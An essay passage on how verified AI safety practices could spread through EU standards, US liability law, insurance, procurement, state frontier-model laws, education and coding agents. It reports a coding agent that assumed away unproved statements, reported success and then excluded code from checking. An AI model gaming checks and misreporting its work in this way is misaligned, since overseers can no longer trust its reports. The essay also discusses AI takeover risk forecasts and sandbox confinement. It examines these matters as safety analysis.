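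Two other parts of the regulation affect the infusion pump. The first narrows the meaning of "safety component" to AI that the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A network that stops the pump when the dose becomes dangerous clearly qualifies. A network that sets the normal dose might not, because the manufacturer could describe it as automation. It could still be high-risk if it counts as a medical device in its own right. Otherwise, it could face lighter rules than the network that stops the pump, even though it is the one that causes the dangerous dose.

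The second is a grace period. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the duties begin, it can keep selling identical units without meeting them. The duties apply once it significantly changes the design. A company with an unproved controller therefore has a reason to launch it before August 2028 and leave the design unchanged afterwards, even if a better one becomes available.

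### Who sits on JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes, and to make consultants name their clients.

The Commission replied that it held no official figures on whom the experts represent. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The questionnaire doesn't settle the complaint, because "independent" could cover a consultant with an AI company as a client, and a count of experts gives little indication of who has the time to write the drafts. The committee's platform lists no affiliation for each expert except the national standards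 body that appointed them. When participants use information from meetings, the code of conduct forbids them to reveal one another's identity or employer without consent.

Still, the committee includes people who can speak for the public. The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standards work. The small-business group leads the working group that wrote the quality management standard, and the consumer group has experts in every working group. The environmental group mostly watches. Seven Commission officials are registered as non-voting observers. None of these groups is an obvious advocate for proof, so advocacy for it depends on the few researchers and tool makers who know what a verifier can do.

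The Commission also refused to apply its own conflict-of-interest rules, because they would exclude companies that make AI and the committee would lose those companies' expertise. That concern is reasonable, but the committee could require disclosure of conflicts of interest without excluding anyone.

The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), which summarises the decision of 25 November, finds no maladministration. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, accepted that the Commission properly reviews the content of standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open. She publicised this two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). An Ombudsman can't compel the Commission, and it is unclear how far the Commission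 can compel CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. Anjinho (2026) had raised that question in an April letter, which asked for a meeting about what legal instruments the Commission has.

Finished standards are easier to see than drafts. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public interest requires access to them. The Commission accepts that it must disclose a standard once it has cited it, so a lecturer should be able to obtain EN 18286 without buying it. The court's reasoning doesn't extend to ISO/IEC 24029-2 unless the EU cites that too. A new law may change parts of this system. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes the Commission's October proposal to replace the rules on European standards. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*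 (2026) reports that the proposal is meant to speed up standards development and give smaller companies more say.

### Negligence and the standard of care

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. Some lawyers argue that it needs one less than people think, because voluntary standards already shape the standard of care in court. If a chatbot or a pump injures someone, the victim's lawyer can show the jury a published standard and ask why the company didn't follow it. Companies follow the standard to protect themselves, so it binds them in practice without legislation.

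American courts generally let juries consider such standards. A case about blood banks shows how influential they can be. William Snyder contracted HIV from a transfusion in 1984, when the voluntary standards of the American Association of Blood Banks didn't call for an indirect test that could have screened out some infected donors. In 1996 New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled that the association itself owed Snyder a duty of care, partly because blood banks and regulators relied so heavily on its standards.

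A company can follow every standard and still be held liable. In the leading case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs had lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey in 1928. Other tugs had heard the weather warnings by radio and taken shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, so the owner of the two tugs could say it had followed the custom of the trade. An appeals court held it liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

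This precedent could encourage the use of proof, because an injured patient's lawyer could compare a pump maker without a verifier to a tug owner without a radio. A court might then weigh the cost of the precaution against the harm it prevents, a test that Hand later expressed as a formula. A company is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a proof of the dose limit costs $200,000, and without it there is a 1 per cent chance that the pump causes $30 million of harm. P × L is $300,000, so skipping the proof is negligent. If the manufacturer's tests have already cut the chance to 0.1 per cent, P × L falls to $30,000 and skipping the proof is reasonable.

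The formula's result depends on P, the probability of failure, which the two sides would dispute. Tests can't measure that probability for conditions nobody tested. Most juries never see the formula and instead decide whether the company took reasonable care.

Injured people can also sue over a defective design without showing that the company was careless. In many states, they have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. A design template, to use Russell's term, would have the most force in an American court when it helps them meet this requirement. Once one manufacturer sells a pump with a proved controller at a similar price, people injured by any other manufacturer's pump can compare the two designs. Nobody can point to a proved alternative to a large language model, so people harmed by chatbots have to rely on other alternatives, such as better warnings or age checks.

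AI cases offer only modest support for the claim that standards already bind. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. The driver had taken his eyes off the road while using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, on a kind of road it wasn't designed for. The jurors could reach that verdict without finding that Tesla had broken any technical standard. In another Florida case, over a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The settlement may frighten other companies, but no jury decided how much care a chatbot company owes.

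The argument therefore holds for standards that contain a definite precaution, which can become very hard to ignore in court, as the blood banks' standard did. It is weaker for most current AI standards, under which companies assess their risks and document the results, because a company can usually produce the documents.

Some legislatures have gone further and made following a standard a legal defence. Since 2018, an Ohio business that follows a recognised cybersecurity framework has had a defence to certain lawsuits over data breaches. Texas gives companies a similar defence when its attorney general sues under the state's AI law, if they substantially follow a recognised framework for managing AI risks. These laws give companies a reason to adopt a standard, but they also fix the level of care at what the standard requires, which the court refused to do in *The T.J. Hooper*.

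New EU product liability rules will link standards and liability more closely. EU countries are due to apply the rules, which cover software, to products sold after 9 December 2026. If an injured person shows that a product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered, the court will presume that the product was defective. Following a harmonised standard will make it easier for a manufacturer to show that it met the requirement, but won't make it immune from liability.

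### Insurance and government purchasing

Insurers enforced boiler inspections and paid for Underwriters Laboratories because they bore the cost of explosions and fires. With AI, insurers have so far been at least as keen to avoid the cost of harm as to take it on. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI from ordinary business liability cover. Insurers that use these clauses have no reason to inspect for the risks they exclude.

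Exclusions could create demand for a specialist alternative. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, combines a standard for AI agents with audits and insurance, an arrangement close to Hartford's. Its standard relies on tests and controls. Insurers could most easily reward proofs about the software around a model. If engineers have proved that an agent can't leave its sandbox, an insurer can rule out some kinds of claim, provided the proof's assumptions hold. It can't do that with a test score, because it has few past losses to judge the score against.

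Government buyers can set conditions without waiting for losses or lawsuits. US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive information must use products that accredited laboratories have tested against a government standard, so companies that want to sell to them have their products tested. The 2001 edition of that standard had four levels, and the highest required suppliers to provide a formal model of the product's security policy and an informal proof that the design matched it. Most suppliers chose lower levels, which agencies generally accepted. The Orange Book's top class had failed to spread for the same reason.

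The government's rules for buying AI are much less specific. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it in use. An agency that buys infusion pumps for veterans' hospitals could go further on its own and ask bidders for a dose limit backed by a proof that the agency can recheck. The agency would be wise to start with products that at least two suppliers can provide, because a buyer with only one possible supplier tends to relax its own rules, as Britain's Ministry of Defence did.

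### State laws on frontier developers

Three American states have passed laws for the companies that build the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage in one incident. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers.

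New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, so the publicity may matter more than the fine. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, beginning in 2028.

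California takes the unusual approach of requiring a developer's framework to describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's best practices. The law names no particular standard, so a company can choose those that suit it. But if a committee published a product standard for the sandboxes around AI agents, a large developer that left it out of its framework would be expected to explain why.

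An auditor needs a definite standard to judge a company against. The most obvious is the company's own framework, which is specific to its models and lets an auditor check whether staff ran the tests the company promised. But the company wrote the framework, which can be easy to pass if it is vague. ISO/IEC 42001 comes from outside the company, but an auditor could use it to check only whether the company manages risk in an orderly way, not whether its models are dangerous. Shared tests from the AI safety institutes would let auditors assess the models more directly, if governments agreed on them.

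None of these would let an auditor certify that a frontier model is safe. An auditor could, however, determine whether a company has proved something narrower, such as that the sandbox around its agents blocks unauthorised network connections. The company would have to supply the specification, the proof and a list of assumptions, and the auditor would run an independent checker. If the company promised this in its framework, California's existing law, SB 53, would require it to keep the promise. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which should discourage a developer from writing "proved" when it means "tested".

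### Proof before release

Russell would go beyond published frameworks and require developers to show that a system is safe before they release it. If regulators instead had to prove that a model was dangerous, a company could keep selling a model that nobody understood, and would benefit from making it harder to understand.

Russell also supports liability. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), which he co-wrote, calls for governments to hold frontier developers legally accountable for harms that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. Unlike a fixed rule, liability covers dangers that no regulator thought of. It works less well for the disasters Russell worries about most, because a company can't pay for more damage than it and its insurers are worth, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no court to sue in. His programme therefore needs both liability,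 which can deal with ordinary accidents, and approval before release, which has to deal with disasters.

Critics object that companies would learn to meet the paperwork requirements and neglect their purpose. The French company PIP had the kind of certified quality system that a process standard requires, but for years it filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, and hundreds of thousands of women received them. A German inspection body, TÜV Rheinland, audited the system repeatedly and didn't discover the fraud, because PIP hid the silicone before announced visits. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that such a body has no general duty to examine the devices or make unannounced visits, although it must act if it sees signs of trouble.

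Russell evidently takes this danger seriously. He signed an open letter about the EU's rules for the most powerful models (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Harmonised standards wouldn't currently solve this problem, because the Commission requested them for high-risk systems. Companies that make general-purpose models can instead follow a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

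Requiring proof would guard against some kinds of empty paperwork, such as a risk assessment filled with reassuring prose, because a sound checker rejects invalid proofs. A company could still choose a useless dose limit or range of readings, or verify one network and install another, much as PIP had one silicone approved and used another.

After the PIP scandal, the EU required unannounced inspections of medical device makers at least once every five years. Inspectors could check proved controllers in a similar way, by taking a pump from a hospital shelf, extracting its network and running the checker on that copy. Doctors and patients' representatives, rather than the manufacturer, would help set the dose limit and the range of readings.

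## Whether these channels can keep pace with AI

Suppose researchers published a good design template for small AI controllers at the end of 2026. How soon developers used it would depend on the channel. Earlier cases give a rough idea:

| Route | Basis for the estimate | Delay | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional course | A lecturer who already knows the method | Under a year | 2027 |
| International standard | ISO's usual process | About 3 years | 2029 |
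| Textbook | The assistance game, 2016 to 2020 | 4 years | 2030 |
| Courses with a shared factory | Chip design, 1977 to 1982 | 5 years | 2031 |
| Harmonised standard | JTC 21's first, 2021 to 2026 | 5 years | 2031 |
| Compulsory part of a degree | Guidelines, then new courses, then graduates | 13 years | 2039 |

The 13 years in the last row are an illustrative sum. The next curriculum guidelines should appear around 2033. If departments then take two years to revise their degrees, the first students on the new courses would start in 2035 and graduate in 2039. If engineers work for 40 years, each year's graduates replace about 2.5 per cent of the profession, so only about a quarter of engineers would have the training by 2049, even if every university made the change at the same time.

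In 1985 Redwine and Riddle studied how long software technologies of the 1960s and 1970s, such as Unix and structured programming, took to mature. Pfleeger (1998), in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*, reports that the technologies took an average of 17 years, with a range of 11 to 23, to go from a clearly formulated idea to being ready to spread through the profession. Researchers were verifying small neural networks by 2018, and 17 years from then would be 2035.

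Redwine and Riddle's 1985 study included formal verification. More than 40 years later, Petre estimates that under 1 per cent of software engineers can apply formal methods, so some technologies never become popular. Pfleeger cautions that Redwine and Riddle defined "technology" loosely, mixing individual tools with whole fields. She also prefers to count only the developers whom a method would help, which would make formal verification's record look less poor. Finally, developers in the 1960s and 1970s had to learn a method before they could use it, a requirement that AI tools are starting to change.

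### What the forecasts imply

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals are in charge, and even an American president is as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person facing the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He later put the risk over the next year nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). A steady risk of 10 per cent a year would come to about 27 per cent over three years.

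A panel of AI experts gave much later dates for a different event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when AI will outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, said 2047.

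The panel answered in April and May 2026, before AI systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, which Christiano cites as a reason for changing his mind. There were already signs that the panel's near-term forecasts were too cautious. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

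If Christiano is right, a standard proposed today would appear about when his three years end, and the new graduates would arrive a decade too late. Only changes that take months could help, such as a laboratory verifying the software that confines its agents. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take at least months. Verified software could help protect them.

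The panel's forecast allows more time. Multiplying its medians gives roughly a 20 per cent chance that such AI exists by 2039, so the first graduates would probably finish their training before it does. But a quarter of engineers would not have the training until 2049, only a year before the experts' median date.

Hospitals and airlines may also adopt AI long after it becomes capable. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that adoption takes decades and is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned buildings and jobs around it. A tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in testing relied partly on diagnoses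 doctors had already made. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to wait. A pump standard that appeared in 2031 might therefore still be early enough for hospitals, but it would not protect against an AI takeover that began inside a laboratory.

With forecasts this far apart, it would be sensible to work on fast and slow channels together, but both need the same few specialists. A verification researcher who spends three years on a standards committee has less time to build tools, and better tools would help under either forecast.

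### A few laboratories or many firms

Only a few companies build the strongest models, so researchers could try to persuade those companies directly to adopt provably safe designs. The companies have money and skilled staff, and only they can examine their models' internals and see attacks across all their customers. If a handful of them verified the sandboxes around their agents, most of the world's most capable AI systems would have that protection without a standards committee having to agree first.

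However, a laboratory can't foresee how every customer will use its model. It could prove that an agent never leaves its sandbox, but a hospital could then put its prescription system inside the sandbox. In *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed*, a cybersecurity practitioner uses the term "factory-gate fallacy" for the belief that safety is finished where a product is made. Airlines need safety staff, just as aircraft makers do. Since 2011, American regulators have expected banks to check the financial models they use, including those they buy from others. The EU's AI Act also requires organisations that use high-risk AI to monitor it and provide human oversight.

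The practitioner compares nine industries, but started from cybersecurity and used the chatbot Claude to extend the comparison to the others. The comparison is therefore a collection of supporting examples, and a systematic survey might have found exceptions. The essay's figures on current practice are more informative. In a 2025 survey of more than 670 professionals, about 77 per cent of organisations were working on AI governance, and around half of the people doing this work were in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance departments. Firms appear to be hiring policy writers more quickly than they are hiring people who can question a specification.

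Which audience matters more depends on the danger. The risk that Christiano describes comes from the strongest models, so reaching the laboratories matters most. The risk of a wrong dose from a pump depends at least as much on the manufacturer and the hospital, where somebody has to notice when patients' readings fall outside the range that a proof covers. A course or a product standard could spread that modest skill.

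### Building proof into coding agents

The choice between the two audiences matters less once AI writes most software, because leading laboratories also make the coding agents that other firms use. A laboratory can change its agent's default behavior for all users with one update, so developers could get proofs without taking a course. If a developer asked for a pump controller, for example, the agent could request the dose limit and the range of readings, write the code, run a verifier, and list what it had proved and what it had assumed.

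Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* describes a team at StrongDM, a security software company, that announced in February 2026 that its people neither write nor review code. They write specifications and test scenarios, and AI agents do the rest. At a company like this, a habit that programmers never write down no longer affects the code.

Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, gives the most detailed evidence that AI agents can do this work instead. Philipp, who works for a German security company, supervised agents as they wrote encryption and messaging software in SPARK, a programming language with its own prover. AI wrote almost all of the nearly 78,000 lines, and the prover confirmed 49,280 statements about them. One encryption scheme took about six hours of supervision, compared with six weeks for a junior developer who did comparable work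 by hand. Allowing for review and preparation, Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving, but the estimate rests on that single comparison.

The agents followed a "skill", a text file containing rules for provable code, worked examples and advice on failed proofs. After each project, the agent added what it had learned to the file. Conway had revised her draft textbook between terms in much the same way, but lecturers then had to teach it to people, whereas an agent can use a new skill file immediately. The file worked with agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

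Larger projects followed in the autumn. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs ran to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Google DeepMind's agents spent four weeks proving properties of the messaging app Signal. AI Founders' *DeepMind's Agents Wrote 6.5 Million Lines of Proof for Signal* (2026) reports that humans wrote 26,000 lines, or one for every 250 the agents wrote, and notes that the result doesn't prove Signal secure.

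Mathematics shows how quickly a practice can spread in this way. Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can check their own papers in Lean. Lean's programming tools had been installed more than 250,000 times by June, according to a presentation from Lean (2026). That is close to Petre's upper limit for the number of engineers who can apply formal methods, though many people install a tool and never learn to use it.

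Philipp's agents also showed how the approach fails. When one couldn't prove some statements about an encryption scheme, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. Philipp added a rule against this to the skill file, but the agent later excluded code from checking in many places. Some exclusions are legitimate, so a person had to review them. An agent can ignore an instruction file, as people can ignore a code of ethics, so a company needs a checker that the agent can't alter and a list of everything the agent left unchecked.

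The checker can have faults too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that Lean had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let a false proof through, and recommends extra tests whenever AI wrote the proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a tester of the verified compression library zlib found a memory error in the Lean runtime. The proof had not covered the runtime, which is the software on which the verified program runs. Lean's developers host independent versions of the checker, so that a disagreement between two of them can reveal a mistake in either.

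In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, argues that the company that supplies the AI should not also control the verification, because it would have a conflict of interest. This leaves standards committees with the useful and fairly small job of extending the open formats and declared assumptions suggested earlier for proofs about neural networks to cover coding agents. Rules would also reach firms that switch the checks off. In a scheme Pfleeger describes, the last 16 per cent of adopters usually take up a technology only when a manager, customer or standards body compels them, and a safety practice needs to reach them too.

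### Whether people can judge specifications

Supporters of this approach expect people to focus on the specification. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026), by an employee of Google Research, describes a hypothetical reviewer who reads a 25-line specification while a proof checker checks the code. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) concludes that engineers must understand specifications deeply but need not become experts in formal methods.

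Most programmers don't seem to have that understanding yet. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) describes an experiment in which 86 Python programmers were shown short functions with AI-written assertions, which are conditions the function's result must satisfy. The programmers recognised 74 per cent of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones as incorrect. They were about equally confident in both cases.

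In one of the paper's examples, a function should return true if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. The AI's assertion requires that when the function returns true, the list contains two unequal numbers that close together. For the list 2, 2, 5 and a threshold of 1, true is the correct result because the two 2s are zero apart, but the assertion fails because they are equal. The assertion also checks nothing when the function returns false. A reader can easily miss both faults because the assertion's wording closely resembles the task description.

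AI can't yet write specifications reliably either. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) gave models 581 programming problems in ordinary language and asked for formal specifications. They ran each specification on test cases, including some that competitors had written to break one another's programs. The best model wrote an acceptable specification for 77.8 per cent of the problems, and other leading models did so for 51 to 58 per cent, though newer models have since been released.

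If the two results are roughly combined, 778 of every 1,000 specifications from the best model would be right and 222 wrong. Reviewers as accurate as Kaufman and Murali's programmers would accept 576 of the right ones and 113 of the wrong ones. About 16 per cent of the accepted specifications would then be wrong, compared with 22 per cent of all specifications before review. The experiments used different tasks, so the exact figures mean little, but they suggest that having an untrained programmer read the specification gives weak protection against errors.

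De Moura hopes that AI will help by explaining specifications in plain language. Kaufman and Murali tested this and found that the explanations did not improve programmers' judgements overall. Inaccurate explanations led to worse judgements than accurate ones, and made programmers more confident than having no explanation did. Asking another AI to judge is better than nothing, but Agarwal and colleagues found that an AI judge missed 26 per cent of the faults that their test cases exposed.

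Running examples seems more promising than reading or explaining. Anyone who tried the list 2, 2, 5 would find the error in seconds, and an agent could show its user a few deliberately awkward cases like this before starting a proof. De Moura also suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification, then having the AI write a fast one and prove that the two agree. Courses could teach both habits. Kaufman and Murali didn't test whether training improves people's judgement, so anyone who designs such a course should measure whether it does.

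Larger systems need a different kind of judgement. *Specula* (2026), a paper on agents that write specifications for existing systems, reports that the agents cannot reliably choose how much detail to include without expert guidance. For well-known designs, they also tend to write the textbook rule even where the engineers deliberately departed from it. An expert who knows why the system differs would have to catch this error.

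### What AI can take from safety engineering

All of this assumes there is a sound practice to spread. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thinks much of it already exists. In posts from 2021 and 2022, he argued that AI would become safe if developers adopted the practices of other engineering professions, and called rejecting those practices one of the "dumbest mistakes" clever people had made. He wanted hundreds of pages setting out how a system should behave in each area of use and how much error to tolerate.

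Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who previously worked as a physicist at an engineering firm, replies in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* His colleagues at the firm built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a probe that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each part had to do and what conditions it would face, and they could calculate the performance of the whole from the properties of its parts. Their tests produced detailed measurements to compare with the calculations, so even a passed test could reveal that they had misunderstood something. The solar instrument worked the first time, though nobody could rehearse the flight.

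Byrnes argues that general AI lacks both the specification and the understanding. His example is an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a cloud computing business, because Bezos and his staff hadn't invented it yet. An AI with that ability would be valuable because it could do things its makers hadn't thought of.

One answer is to specify only what the AI must not do, as Russell proposes with his red lines. Byrnes replies that a capable AI would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions that it followed to the letter, and that if developers could make it follow the spirit of the list, the single instruction "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages of rules. This argument is persuasive for a rule such as "don't break the law", but less so for a rule that software outside the AI can enforce, such as a ban on opening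 network connections, because the AI's interpretation of such a rule doesn't matter.

Byrnes still thinks developers need safety engineering. He calls its practices the "bare minimum" for a system that has to work the first time in a new situation, which is how he sees the release of very capable AI. He and Achiam disagree mainly about whether anyone can do this engineering for AI yet. Byrnes has the better case on this point, because writing a specification, however long, doesn't give engineers a model that predicts whether a neural network will follow it.

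One commenter on the essay objects that engineers could still make AI extremely reliable at narrow tasks, just as vehicle engineers make vehicles reliable without solving every problem that traffic causes. Byrnes compares this to building a car that is safe on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour, when people intend to drive it fast in cold rain. A monitor can confine an infusion pump to the conditions covered by the manufacturer's proof by stopping it whenever a reading leaves the proven range. A company can't confine an AI this way if it wants the AI to invent new businesses.
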